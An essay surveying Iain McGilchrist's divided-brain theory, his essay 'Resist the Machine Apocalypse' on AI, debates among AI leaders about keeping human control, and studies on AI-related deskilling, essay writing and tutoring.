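# Iain McGilchrist's warnings about a culture reshaped in the image of the machine

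## The theory of two hemispheres and a culture that favours one, 2009–2021

Iain McGilchrist is a British psychiatrist, literary scholar and philosopher who taught English at Oxford before he trained in medicine and became a consultant at the Bethlem Royal and Maudsley Hospital in London. In two long books, *The Master and His Emissary* (2009) and *The Matter with Things* (2021), he argues that the two halves of the brain attend to the world in different ways, and that Western culture has come to trust the narrower way. Since 2022 he has extended this theory to artificial intelligence, and his warnings about machines make little sense without it.

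McGilchrist's theory grew out of his discontent with literary criticism. In *Can the divided brain tell us anything about the ultimate nature of reality?*, a 2011 summary of the first book, he recalls that whatever he prized in a great poem seemed to fall apart once he spelled it out. He turned to medicine to see at first hand how brain and body affect the mind. In 1990 he heard the psychiatrist John Cutting lecture on what people lose after damage to the right hemisphere, which McGilchrist's teachers had rated about as highly as a chimpanzee. The losses are extensive and include much of a person's grasp of what is implicit or unique. It seemed to him that criticism lacked this same grasp.

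### Two kinds of attention

In *The Master and His Emissary*, McGilchrist (2009) argues that both hemispheres of the brain take part in reason, language, imagery and creativity. He thinks nearly all of the popular account is wrong. In that account, the left hemisphere handles language and reason and is dull but dependable, while the right handles pictures and feelings and is creative but flighty. Some versions even make the left hemisphere male and the right female. In a new preface written ten years later, McGilchrist (2022) adds that the left hemisphere is more prone to anger, denial and jumping to conclusions, and that the right understands some of the subtlest parts of language although it usually cannot speak.

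McGilchrist's hemisphere theory holds that the two halves of the brain differ mainly in how they attend to the world, and much less in which tasks they perform. He compares them to a surgeon and a scrub nurse, who work on the same operation at the same time but have different jobs. He allows for overlap and individual variation, and confines the theory to the usual arrangement of the brain, which he estimates about 95 per cent of people have.

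His standard illustration is a feeding bird. To pick a seed out of the grit around it, the bird needs attention fixed on a small, already identified target. With only that kind of attention, it would soon fall to a hawk, because it would notice only what it was looking for. So it also needs wide, sustained attention, open to whatever turns up, whether a predator or a mate. One mass of nerve tissue can hardly do both at once, and he argues that this is why the brain evolved as two. Birds tend to inspect their food with the right eye, which is connected to the left hemisphere, and to watch for danger with the left eye, which is connected to the right.

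He finds the same separation in human anatomy. The corpus callosum, the main band of fibres between the hemispheres, links only about 2 per cent of the neurons in the cortex, and much of its function is inhibitory, with activity on one side damping activity on the other. Across species, bigger brains have proportionately fewer of these links. This is odd in an organ that works by making connections, unless the separation is useful. McGilchrist proposes that it keeps two incompatible kinds of attention from interfering with each other.

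McGilchrist uses "attention" to mean the way a person is open to the world, which shapes what that person finds there. Someone pricing the timber in a wood and someone out for a walk notice different things about the same trees. In his account, narrow attention yields a world of separate objects that are familiar, fixed, sorted into categories and ready for use. Broad attention yields a world in which everything is particular, changing and bound up with its context, and in which much of what matters, such as a joke, a melody or a ritual, would be lost if it were explained.

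McGilchrist compares the first picture to a map and the second to the land. A general needs a map to plan a campaign, and the map, a simplified representation of the land, is useful because it leaves almost everything out. McGilchrist objects only when people mistake the map for the land. He thinks the left hemisphere is poorly equipped to notice this mistake because it can't see what the map omits.

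McGilchrist therefore argues that the two kinds of attention should work in a set order. Experience arrives first through the right hemisphere, the left takes it apart and makes it explicit, and the right puts the results back into a whole. A pianist is drawn to a sonata, then drills difficult passages and analyses the harmony, and finally has to forget the drill to perform. The title of the first book comes from a fable that McGilchrist attributes loosely to Nietzsche. A wise ruler sends out emissaries to govern the distant parts of his domain. The cleverest of them mistakes the ruler's restraint for weakness and usurps him, and the domain falls into ruin. The ruler, or master, stands for the right hemisphere and the emissary for the left. McGilchrist writes throughout as if the hemispheres had opinions and ambitions, which makes the books vivid but also makes it easy to lose track of where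 the neurology stops.

*The Matter with Things* offers far more evidence for the ranking of the hemispheres. Prospect's *Iain McGilchrist and the battle over the left-brain, right-brain theory* (2022), a favourable review, describes two volumes of nearly 1,600 pages with more than 5,000 footnotes. The first part draws on brain imaging, experiments that briefly suppress one hemisphere, and lesion studies, which infer what a brain area does from what people lose when it is damaged. After damage to the right hemisphere, some patients insist that a paralysed arm works normally or belongs to somebody else. From many such cases, McGilchrist concludes that the right hemisphere is the better guide to reality, in judgment and intelligence as well as in emotion. The later parts extend this to philosophy, where he argues that a machine is a poor model of the universe and that value and the sacred are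 real features of the universe. Neuroscientists have objected to parts of the brain science, but McGilchrist needs the ranking, because without it a culture's move from one kind of attention to the other would be only a change of taste.

### From brains to a culture

According to McGilchrist, people merge the two hemispheres' pictures of the world in daily life without noticing. When they reflect or argue, they need to be consistent, but the pictures contradict each other. They then have to favour one, and the left hemisphere's is far easier to put into words. A society that settles its affairs through explicit public debate makes this choice repeatedly.

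The cultural shift McGilchrist describes does not require brains to have changed. In *Resist the Machine Apocalypse*, a 2024 essay for the American magazine *First Things*, he compares the modern West to someone who buys a radio, finds a couple of channels worth hearing and after a while listens to only one, though the radio is the same as before. He calls the condition of such a culture left-hemisphere dominance, meaning a habit of trusting narrow, controlling attention over broad attention.

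In *A Revolution in Thought?*, a lecture on what he sees as the linked crises of the present, McGilchrist says he believes the West has come to favour one hemisphere three times. He dates the start of the three cycles to Greece around the sixth century BC, Rome around the end of the Republic and the start of the Empire, and the Renaissance. In his account, each began with a burst of creativity that came from the two kinds of attention working in balance. At most a few stable centuries followed before the civilisation overreached, its administration grew, and the desire for control displaced older values. Greece and Rome collapsed, and he thinks the modern West has been on the same course since the Enlightenment.

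Three cases are not many, and the method relies heavily on the historian's judgment. McGilchrist treats straight lines as a mark of the left hemisphere and cites the gridded towns of the late Roman Empire. But the Greek planner Hippodamus laid out the port of Piraeus on a grid in the fifth century BC, when, by his account, Greek culture was flourishing. The 2009 book is also less tidy than the later summaries, since it describes swings in both directions and counts Romanticism as a recovery of the right hemisphere's view. Overcoming Bias' *The Master and His Emissary*, a blog post about the book, agrees that people now watch less for surprises and calculate more, but attributes this to living in safer, more artificial surroundings that they understand better, which would make the change a sensible adaptation.

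McGilchrist would reply that the artificial surroundings are the problem. Ordinarily, people test a theory against experience. In his image, the left hemisphere supplies a model and the right looks out of the window to see whether it fits. Since the Industrial Revolution, and above all in the past half-century, people have filled the view with things made to the model's specification, such as straight edges, standard parts, screens, and offices that run on forms. The right hemisphere still checks the model, but finds that it fits because the surroundings were built to match it. People then trust the model more and build more of the same. He also describes two other self-reinforcing cycles. In one, technology and bureaucracy weaken the kinds of attention that might have resisted them. In the other, a technical culture promotes people who already think its way.

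One experiment he cites in 2009 gives the loop some support. Researchers showed Japanese and American volunteers photographs of city streets, and both groups paid more attention to context after seeing Japanese scenes than after American ones. So surroundings can shift attention, at least briefly. The experiment cannot show whether these shifts add up over generations or have anything to do with hemispheres.

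If the loop is real, what could break it? McGilchrist names five things that used to show people the limits of their theories, and says that all of them are fading:

- the natural world, which most people a century ago had around them and many now seldom meet;
- a coherent shared culture, which handed on experience without having to spell it out;
- the body as something a person lives, where the modern habit is to own and maintain it, rather like a sports car;
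- great art, now too often a vehicle for a concept;
- a sense of something sacred that is real but beyond everyday language.

Nature, mortality and art all confront people with something they cannot wholly control or put into words. Nobody designed a mountain or chose to be mortal, and no paraphrase can replace a Bach Passion. In his 2009 book, McGilchrist compares a culture cut off from such experiences to a hall of mirrors whose exits have been blocked one after another.

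These steps do not all rest on the same kind of support. The claims that the hemispheres attend differently and that the right is more reliable are about brains, so experiments and studies of patients can support or contradict them. The claim that Greece, Rome and the modern West declined by the same route is an interpretation of history, which brain scans cannot confirm. Calling a tax office or a housing estate "left-hemisphere" is an analogy. In the feedback loop, the idea that surroundings train attention is ordinary psychology and can be tested, but the identification of modern surroundings with one hemisphere rests on resemblance.

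McGilchrist is not entirely consistent about whether he is explaining cultural change. In the later preface he says that he is describing patterns, not offering a theory of what causes cultures to change, but the feedback loop he describes is a causal explanation. He also asserts there, as "a literal truth", that society is coming to resemble people with right-hemisphere deficits. He bases this partly on reports from teachers that a quarter to a third of children aged five to seven need to be taught how to read faces. He admits that these reports are anecdotal, and they are weak evidence for such a large claim.

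### The world imagined in 2009

In the last chapter of *The Master and His Emissary*, McGilchrist asks what people would notice if the left hemisphere's view all but suppressed the right's.

In the culture McGilchrist imagines, people would notice bureaucracy first. Fewer of them would do work that involved anything real, and more would handle plans, strategies and paperwork, until documenting or justifying a job crowded out the job itself. McGilchrist borrows a list of what bureaucracies need from the sociologist Peter Berger and his colleagues, including anonymity, predictability and justice understood as equal treatment, and he sees the left hemisphere's preferences in every item. Officials would judge human affairs as people judge a machine, by how much it can do, how fast and how precisely. Increasing any of these can do harm in dealings between people.

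Skill and judgment would go next. Both develop slowly through practice and are hard to measure, so institutions would distrust them. Paper qualifications would replace experience. Administrators would reduce skills to "algorithmic procedures" that they could write down and, where necessary, regulate. Numbers would replace the response to a particular person or circumstance, and moral questions would become calculations of benefit. Professions that depend on trust, such as medicine, teaching and the priesthood, would come under suspicion and then be managed. People would grow passive and inclined to use things simply because they were available.

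McGilchrist expects a government with this outlook to introduce constant camera monitoring, the interception of private communications and a DNA database, citing exceptional threats against which these measures would do little good. They would instead strengthen the state against the individual. "Panoptical control" (after the panopticon, a prison design in which one guard can observe every inmate) would become an end in itself. As the state took over more decisions, people would feel less responsible for their own lives.

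These deserve somewhat less credit as forecasts because Britain had set up its national DNA database in 1995, and cameras already covered many of its town centres when the book came out. McGilchrist himself presents this future as near, and he closes the passage by remarking that the emissary's goal seems "within sight". The chapter is best read as a description of Britain in 2009 that offers a single explanation for what it describes. Still, it shows that his worries about lost skill and constant surveillance did not come from the recent excitement over AI. In this passage, administrators turn judgment into procedure without the help of intelligent software.

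Berger had described the bureaucratic mind without mentioning hemispheres, and Alexis de Tocqueville, whom McGilchrist also quotes, foresaw in the nineteenth century that small, complicated rules would strangle democracies. This raises the question of how much the hemisphere explanation adds. In the later preface McGilchrist answers that the brain science turns a list of separate complaints into one picture, and that it gives people a reason to distrust the left hemisphere's view wherever they recognise it. The second point is better, but it depends entirely on the ranking of the hemispheres. The first is open to an objection that the philosopher and physician Ray Tallis raised at a workshop on the book. Malik (2013), in *divided brain divided world*, reports Tallis's objection that a thesis so systematic, resting on some 2,500 sources, looks rather left-hemisphere itself.

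McGilchrist also argues that the imagined world fails by its own standard, which is to maximise happiness. In polls he cites, 52 per cent of British people called themselves very happy in 1957, but only 36 per cent did half a century later, when they were three times richer. Japanese incomes per head rose by about 500 per cent in real terms over four decades or more, with no gain in reported happiness. He argues that social ties predict contentment much better than wealth does. This evidence against money as a route to happiness does not depend on his theory of the hemispheres.

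He saw grounds for hope. The falseness of a wholly managed world might drive people to look for a way out, as he thinks it did in earlier periods, though he doubted that it would work as well this time. He also looked to East Asia, particularly Japan, where he believed the two kinds of attention had stayed in better balance. Ten years later he wrote that Eastern cultures were enthusiastically adopting the Western model and seemed likely to outdo the West at it.

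## The argument of "Resist the Machine Apocalypse", 2022–2024

McGilchrist presented his theory to the AI industry on 12 October 2022, in a keynote at World Summit AI in Amsterdam. He spoke in the plenary session, according to Psybertron's *McGilchrist & Natural Information Processing*, a blog post about the talk. Channel McGilchrist's *World Summit AI*, the notice on his website, describes an audience from technology companies, start-ups, investment firms and laboratories. The recording, Channel McGilchrist's *AI World Summit 2022 Dr Iain McGilchrist on Artificial Intelligence*, lasts just under 25 minutes. Mind Matters' *Is AI the Triumph of Left-Brained Thinking?* traces "Resist the Machine Apocalypse" to this lecture and dates its publication in First Things to March 2024.

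OpenAI released ChatGPT seven weeks after the keynote, and McGilchrist's examples predate it. He talks about automated phone lines, cameras that watch faces, and staff who must follow a script. Chatbots were in daily use around the world by the time the essay came out, but he did not add them to his examples. Readers have to infer his view of machines that write and converse from his view of machines in general.

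### Which hemisphere does AI resemble?

In the First Things essay, McGilchrist compares AI to the left hemisphere working at frightening speed across the whole world. He thinks the left hemisphere handles tokens, or symbols that stand in for bits of experience, while the right hemisphere is in touch with the experience itself through the body, the emotions and everything people grasp without spelling it out. In his view, AI has only the tokens, with no sense of the bigger picture or of how a change of context or scale can change everything. He also called AI the left hemisphere "on steroids" in a conversation recounted in NDUS's *Rebalancing Our Brain*.

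McGilchrist also rejects the term "artificial intelligence" in favour of "artificial information-processing", but gives no argument for the new name. Psybertron objects that brains and other living systems process information too, so the label doesn't separate them from computers. One commenter replies that McGilchrist probably means intelligence is more than processing. This reading is more likely, since he told UnHerd in 2023 that machines "can't think at all", but renaming AI doesn't settle whether it can think.

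The comparison also fits poorly with McGilchrist's theory, which is about attention. Here he assigns AI to a hemisphere because of a task it performs, but software does not attend to anything in his sense of the word. *Totalitarian Technics* (Brosnahan, 2025), a philosophical paper on AI in medicine, makes the comparison coherent by treating "left hemisphere" as partly a figure of speech for a broad habit of mind, which people build into their technology and then meet again in the world around them. However, brain research can do little to confirm the comparison when it is read this way.

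The comparison also fits some kinds of AI better than others. In the UnHerd interview, McGilchrist complains that reasonableness has given way to "a rationalising framework such as a computer could follow". That is a fair description of the AI of the 1980s, when programmers wrote down experts' knowledge as explicit rules. Most current systems are neural networks. To train one to recognise a face or continue a sentence, developers show it a huge number of examples and gradually adjust its internal numbers until its outputs fit, without writing rules for the task. What the network has learned is spread over billions of numbers, and nobody can simply read it off as instructions.

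Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on such networks, said in his banquet speech that they excel at modelling "human intuition rather than human reasoning". (BetaKit's *Geoffrey Hinton decries tech companies chasing “short-term profits”* reprints the speech.) McGilchrist credits the right hemisphere with knowledge that is implicit, sensitive to context and hard to put into words. The NDUS article, which largely agrees with McGilchrist, raises the possibility that the networks contain a "digital gestalt", an implicit picture of the world as a whole.

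McGilchrist can still argue from experience. A language model learns about context from how people write about the world, and it has no body with which to check what they write. This is a serious argument, but it does not depend on his theory of the brain's hemispheres, and it is weaker against networks that learn from cameras and robots.

Chatbots resemble McGilchrist's left hemisphere more closely than any example in the keynote. He describes a left hemisphere that, without the right hemisphere to correct it, makes things up when it doesn't know the answer and stays cheerful in the face of disaster. In *Intelligence, Large Language Models, and the Left Hemisphere*, Campbell tried the comparison out on his own AI, and its first response was that he was a genius. After he told it to stop, its response was that the comparison was a decent analogy, especially between invented answers and left-hemisphere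 confabulation (the sincere invention of explanations), but only an analogy. That seems about right, since similar mistakes can have different causes.

Bonnasse-Gahot and Pallier (2026), in *Left-right asymmetry in predicting brain activity from LLMs' representations*, come nearer to a direct test of McGilchrist's theory, though it was not their subject. They used brain scans of 49 English speakers who had listened to *The Little Prince* for about an hour and a half. They fed the same text to a language model at ten stages of its training and measured how well its internal activity predicted activity in each hemisphere. Partway through training, the predictions for the left hemisphere abruptly became better than those for the right. This happened as the model learned grammar, for instance to prefer "Whose hat should Tonya wear?" to "Whose should Tonya wear hat?" It did not coincide with the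 model's progress in arithmetic, pairing brackets, or tests of reasoning and general knowledge. The link with grammar also held for two other models, and for speakers of French and Chinese.

Language models resemble the left hemisphere more than the right in one respect. But neurologists have associated language with the left hemisphere since the nineteenth century, and McGilchrist treats differences in which tasks each hemisphere performs as secondary. Arithmetic and bracket-pairing are the study's purest tests of symbol manipulation. If his comparison were right, the resemblance should have grown as the models improved at these tasks, but it didn't. An earlier paper by the same researchers, *fMRI predictors based on language models of increasing complexity* (2024), found that the largest models predicted brain activity better than the smallest in every region examined, including those in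 the right hemisphere.

Marshall McLuhan, the Canadian media theorist, had already sorted technologies by hemisphere and reached a very different result. McLuhan (1978) linked literate culture to left-hemisphere reasoning. He thought electric media suit the right hemisphere because they surround people with information from everywhere at once. He pictured electric information, carried by satellites and telephones all over the planet, underneath the right hemisphere, "pushing it up, up, up". He suggested that the electronic age might be the first serious threat to the left hemisphere's dominance since the fifth century BC.

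McLuhan and McGilchrist describe the hemispheres in much the same way, and both think a person's surroundings affect which one dominates. They disagree about electronics because McLuhan looked at how the information arrives (all at once), while McGilchrist looks at what it consists of (symbols). The internet has both features. If either man can use the theory to assign the internet to the hemisphere he prefers, the theory does not constrain the answer much.

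McLuhan's division is also older than his interest in the brain. Stantonian (2026), in *McGilchrist and McLuhan*, traces it to McLuhan's 1943 doctoral thesis, a history of the quarrel between scholars who looked for connections and scholars who made divisions. McLuhan linked it to the brain's hemispheres decades later. This lends some weight to Ray Tallis's objection, which Malik reports, that the causes of cultural change lie in the shared human world and not in "intracranial darkness".

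### Seven warnings

McGilchrist writes in First Things, "I am talking about apocalypse now." He means that people are already giving up their liberty, privacy, time, values and talents, calmly and without a fight. He is not predicting a revolt of the machines.

McGilchrist's most ordinary complaint is about customer service. An employer saves wages by replacing staff with software, but customers then do the work unpaid. What used to take a five-minute phone call can now take hours with a program that leads them in circles. If they eventually reach a person, that person has to follow procedures so closely that the customer might as well have stayed with the program. The firm has little reason to weigh its customers' lost time against the wages it saves. This argument doesn't depend on brain science. A competent AI agent might resolve the customer's problem in a minute, which would answer the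 complaint about wasted time but not the worry about staff who have to behave like software.

Brosnahan applies that worry to medicine. AI scribes record a consultation and write up the notes, and their promoters promise doctors more time for patients. He argues that such systems favour information that fits in a record over what a doctor senses in the room, and that doctors risk becoming operators of a machine. He concedes that much depends on whether clinics leave the saved time to doctors and patients or fill it with extra appointments. His paper is a conceptual analysis and does not measure either outcome.

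Loss of skill is a slower danger. McGilchrist believes that people have already lost many abilities by relying on machines, and he asks how they would manage in a shortage, a long power cut, civil disorder or a war. A person who has lost a skill can perform as well as ever while the machine is running, so the loss can go unnoticed until the machine stops. Researchers have since begun to measure how much skill people lose by relying on AI, and in which kinds of work.

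McGilchrist expects machines to take jobs because they cost less than people. He supposes a few clever workers may find new jobs in IT, but this already looks optimistic. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has said that Claude wrote over 90 per cent of its codebase in September 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026). McGilchrist worries as much about the loss of daily human contact as about lost wages, because much of it comes through work that machines could do.

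By 2022 McGilchrist feared that the surveillance state he had imagined in 2009 could become permanent. In China, he writes, the authorities already watch where people go, what they buy, whom they meet and even what their faces reveal, though he cites no evidence for a system that complete. He sees no defence except an arms race in which the "supposed goodies" use AI against the baddies, and he no longer knows who the goodies are. He argues that someone will eventually use any great power for evil, and that a single bad regime with good enough AI could defeat every attempt to resist it. This is the gravest of his warnings and one of the best argued, since it requires only that AI be better at watching people than they are at hiding. He leaves open how good the AI would have to be, and whether a rival state could bring the regime down from outside.

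McGilchrist has a different reason for keeping important decisions away from AI. He holds that all decisions affecting people are moral decisions and can't be calculated, because each case depends on a particular history and on things that people understand through emotion and the body. Goodness, he says, takes a virtuous mind and not just obedience to rules. But rules also protect people from minds that are less virtuous than they appear. A defendant may well prefer a sentencing guideline to a judge's feel for the case. He also assumes that machines follow rules, which is a poor description of a neural network. His argument would be stronger if he based it on responsibility, since a machine can't answer for a cruel sentence as a judge must.

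McGilchrist warns that people may come to see one another as machines. He writes that people with schizophrenia think and behave as if the left hemisphere were in overdrive and the right underactive. The world looks to them like bits and pieces, and other people may seem like machines or zombies. He cites a patient described by the psychiatrist R. D. Laing who was convinced that his wife was a machine. When she laughed at an ordinary joke he told her, he took the laugh as proof that she was a robot. McGilchrist calls this hardly even a parody of a common scientific view of human beings. He fears that something like it could spread if AI became the standard for human behaviour, because people who deal with machines all day have to act more like them.

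Some evidence supports the medical half of this comparison. Brosnahan cites a 2001 study in which schizophrenic patients did about as badly as patients with right-brain damage on a test of understanding and expressing emotion, and very differently from patients with left-brain damage. But similar scores on one kind of test do not establish a common cause, and they have no bearing on healthy people who use computers. McGilchrist told UnHerd that he does not think everyone has schizophrenia, only that people are neglecting the right hemisphere. Laing's case is most useful as an example of a mistake in reasoning, because the husband had decided in advance that nothing his wife did could count as a sign of life.

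McGilchrist's shortest warning is about merging humans with machines, which he thinks would be the surest way to destroy humanity. He calls the aim evil, though not necessarily the people who pursue it. He argues that a merger would degrade the idea of what a life is for and expose people to total control. He does not say where a merger begins, which is odd for a doctor, since many patients already depend on pacemakers and cochlear implants. Elon Musk draws the opposite conclusion from a similar fear. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reports that Musk expects superintelligence to reduce people to something "like pet Labradors" and has backed technology that links brains to computers so that people can keep an advantage.

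### What he accepts and whom he trusts

Despite his warnings, McGilchrist doesn't want to ban AI. He thinks nobody can undo its invention, short of a collapse of civilisation, which he considers far from unlikely. He expects AI to be an enormous help if people use it wisely. It might help to clean up the seas or find less destructive ways of generating power, although he adds that people should perhaps use less power. He welcomes it for specific technical problems in medicine, where he cares more about the quality of life than its length. Otherwise he wants it kept out of daily life as far as possible.

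He sets that last condition because of what he calls resonance, an uncontrollable two-way encounter with other people, nature, art or the sacred. He thinks resonance makes life worth living and is impossible with something that has no freedom or life of its own.

McGilchrist doubts that wisdom is keeping up with technical skill, and compares the result to giving machine guns to toddlers. Some of the people building AI share this doubt. Dario Amodei, who continues to develop AI as chief executive of Anthropic, calls it "deeply unclear" in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) whether society has the maturity to handle the power that AI will bring.

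McGilchrist wants people to resist bureaucracy and micro-management along with the machines. He says a gardener can't make a plant grow, only give it room or crowd it out. He would give able people time, stop asking researchers how many papers they have published, and accept that his trust will sometimes be misplaced. In the UnHerd interview, he describes how a manager asked a distinguished professor of neuropsychiatry at the Maudsley to explain why he had sent a patient for a scan. The professor decided it was time to leave the profession, and left.

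Many professionals will sympathise with McGilchrist's complaint about monitoring, but he offers no evidence for his further claim that it never produces anything better than mediocrity. He also does not discuss the reasons for monitoring. Britain, for example, tightened its checks on doctors after Harold Shipman, a trusted family doctor, murdered more than 200 of his patients.

### Control over people and control over tools

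McGilchrist tells his readers that to succeed with AI they must give up a great deal of control, which he calls a paradox. A few paragraphs later he tells them to remain in control of machines. The two instructions are mostly consistent if the first means giving up control over people and the second means keeping control over tools.

In practice the two kinds of control are harder to separate. To control machines, somebody has to test them, log what they do and check that the people who build and use them behave responsibly. A hospital that wants its doctors to stay in charge of an AI scribe will probably ask them to confirm on another form that they have read the notes. Controlling machines would therefore require some of the bureaucracy McGilchrist wants to abolish. He needs a way to tell useful checks from stifling ones, and his image of the gardener does not provide it.

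He also concludes that machines should relieve people of drudgery, but that "we must leave human affairs to humans", without explaining how to tell the two apart. The phone call whose loss he regrets, for example, was a moment of human contact for the customer, but it may have been drudgery for the employee who answered eighty such calls a day. His claim that every decision affecting people is moral makes the distinction even harder to draw because, taken literally, it covers the design of a power station or a cancer treatment, where he welcomes AI's help.

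Amodei stated a clearer limit in November 2026, during a public dispute over handing decisions to AI. Mills had reported that some Anthropic staff thought humanity should in many cases hand authority to superintelligent systems. She also quoted Amodei as saying in February that in "life-critical, safety-critical cases, we really want to turn it over". Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he wanted people to have agency over the future.

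Amodei called it absurd to suggest that he wanted to surrender human free will. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports that he distinguishes AI that governs society from AI that completes a particular task. He rejects the first, however efficient it might be. His examples of the second are driving a car, designing a cancer drug and writing software. He would slow or stop even such automation where it threatened severe job losses or where AI built its own successors without adequate supervision. The Straits Times notes that he did not address his earlier remarks.

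McGilchrist could accept the cancer drug, but the self-driving car is harder for him. According to Mills, people who favour handing such decisions to machines argue that it makes sense for humans to drive much less once self-driving cars are shown to be safer. McGilchrist holds two principles that conflict here, and he does not rank them. If every decision that affects people is moral, a human should be at the wheel, but if machines should relieve people of drudgery, a commuter in a traffic jam has a good claim to relief.

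Amodei's distinction is easier to apply, but it does little to prevent the kind of government McGilchrist fears most. Suppose a welfare office lets AI decide one claim after another. It has automated a series of tasks, and no parliament has handed over any authority, yet software now governs the claimants. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, whom Castro also quotes, warns of a similar loss, in which people may stop understanding the financial and political systems that control their lives. Lovely (2026), in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, objects that replacing people with machines is itself a political choice that nobody voted for.

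Amodei comes closest to McGilchrist when he concedes that people may want to do some things themselves even where AI does them better, so that they keep their understanding of what is important and their control over it. This concession appears in a Chinese summary of his post, 凤凰网's *阿莫迪否认主张把自由意志交给AI* (2026). McGilchrist lacks a test for which tasks to leave to people, and he could base one on this concession. People would keep a task when doing it is how they come to understand it, or one another. By that test, machines could take over tax returns long before teaching, and whether a machine should answer the phone would depend on why the customer was calling.

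## What studies have since found about AI, skill, attention and time

McGilchrist cites no studies of AI use in "Resist the Machine Apocalypse", but researchers have since tested several of its claims. The most direct evidence is on lost skill.

### Skills that fade and skills that never form

During a colonoscopy, a doctor guides a camera through the bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Software can analyse the same video and flag suspicious spots. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, published by Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues in August 2025, examined four Polish centres that had introduced such software. It covered only the 1,443 patients whose doctors worked without the software, and compared the three months before its introduction with the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per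 cent of patients before and 22.4 per cent after.

This is the kind of loss McGilchrist warned about, and it appeared within months. The size of the fall is uncertain, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, according to HMP Global Learning Network's summary for doctors. The association with AI remained after the researchers allowed for patients' age and sex. Rogelberg (2025) reports in Fortune that the result surprised Romańczyk, who suspects that doctors had come to rely on the software too much.

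The study did not assign patients or doctors at random, though. It compares different patients at different times, and clinics may use the software more on some kinds of patient, which would change who is left for the unaided examinations. Specialists also disagree about the long-term effects. The commentary *Long-term learning and not deskilling* finds a "reassuring signal" in Okumura and colleagues' study of doctors who use detection software.

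The Polish doctors already had their skill, but Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested whether people acquire one in the first place when they can use AI. They recruited 52 programmers who wrote Python every week but had never used Trio, a library (a package of ready-made code) for running several operations at once. Everyone had up to 35 minutes to do two tasks with Trio. Half of them, chosen at random, could consult a chat assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-4o, which could write the complete answer on request. Then they all took a quiz on Trio without AI.

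The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz, about three-quarters of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely scores spread around the average). The AI users were not significantly faster either, partly because some spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant. All of them finished, though, while four of the 26 programmers without AI ran out of time. The gap in scores was widest on questions about finding errors in code. Programmers without AI had run into more errors and had to fix them alone, which is probably how they learned.

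Shen and Tamkin also watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users by what they did with the assistant.

| How they used the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had it find and fix errors repeatedly | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Had it write the code, then asked how the code worked | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
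| Asked for code and explanation together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 min | 65% |

Programmers who had the assistant write the code scored an average of 86 per cent if they then asked about it and 39 per cent if they did not. These groups are tiny, and the programmers chose their own methods, so the curious ones might have scored well anyway. Still, the differences here suggest that relying on machines is several habits, though McGilchrist writes about it as if it were one.

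The experiment lasted about an hour, so it can't show whether the AI users would have caught up after a week's practice. The assistant is also dated, since AI agents can now write whole programs without a conversation. Shen and Tamkin expect people to learn even less with such tools, because phrasing a question takes a little thought.

McGilchrist asks how people without skills would cope in a power cut. These results raise a more everyday problem, because somebody has to check the code that AI writes, and the AI users did worst on the kind of question that checking involves. On average they also rated their own learning lower than the other group rated theirs, which suggests that people can sometimes notice this sort of loss in themselves.

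### Essays, effort and the brain

The most cited study on AI and thinking is *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, by Kosmyna and colleagues (2025) at the MIT Media Lab. They used scalp electrodes (EEG) to record the brain activity of 54 people as they wrote essays with ChatGPT, a search engine or no help. According to *PAUSE* (2026), a paper on a tool that prompts people to reflect on their AI use, the ChatGPT users had the weakest connectivity across networks involved in memory, attention and planning. They also felt the least ownership of their essays and had trouble recalling what they had written. Some of the effects lingered when they later wrote without help. Kosmyna and colleagues call this "cognitive debt".

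Connectivity here means how closely activity at one electrode is tied to activity at another. According to *Prober.ai* (2026), a paper on a writing tutor, the drop in connectivity was in the alpha band, a range of slow brain rhythms, and appeared in comparison with both of the other groups.

The MIT study split 54 people into three groups of about 18, which is few for a measurement as noisy as EEG. In a comment on the paper, Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) congratulate the MIT team but raise concerns about the small sample, parts of the EEG analysis, inconsistent reporting and a lack of the detail that others would need to reproduce the work.

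Even a larger and cleaner study with the same result would provide little evidence about McGilchrist's theory, because the main finding is about overall connectivity, and testing the theory would require comparing the two hemispheres. One might also expect lower connectivity in anyone who is doing less of the work, and it need not mean damage, any more than using a calculator does.

There is some support from another study for the more modest finding that people put in less effort. In *ChatGPT produces more "lazy" thinkers*, Georgiou (2025) randomly assigned students to write an argument with or without ChatGPT, then asked them about their concentration, effort and strategy. The ChatGPT group reported significantly less engagement, but this result comes from a questionnaire about one task. "Attention" in such studies also means concentrating on the task, which in McGilchrist's scheme is closer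 to narrow attention than to the broad attention he fears people are losing.

### An AI tutor in the lesson and an AI tutor on the course site

Tutoring is a harder test because the software is meant to leave people more capable when they stop using it. Two trials from 2026 had opposite results.

*Teaching with Gemini* (Google and Fab AI, 2026) reports a trial with 1,763 pupils in 48 mathematics classes in Sierra Leone. Half of the classes, chosen at random, used Google's Gemini in about half of their lessons for eight weeks. For these lessons, the teacher wrote opening questions for the AI beforehand and introduced the topic in class. Pupils then worked through the material with Gemini in pairs before discussing it as a class. Gemini mostly replied with guiding questions and gave a direct solution in only 2.1 per cent of its messages.

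Pupils in the Gemini classes gained 0.258 standard deviations more than the others, enough to move a middle-ranked pupil to about the 60th percentile. The confidence interval runs from 0.03 to 0.49, so the true effect could be close to zero or nearly twice as large. Stronger pupils benefited most. Google was testing its own product, but an outside organisation, Oxford MeasurEd, ran the tests and scored them without knowing who had used Gemini.

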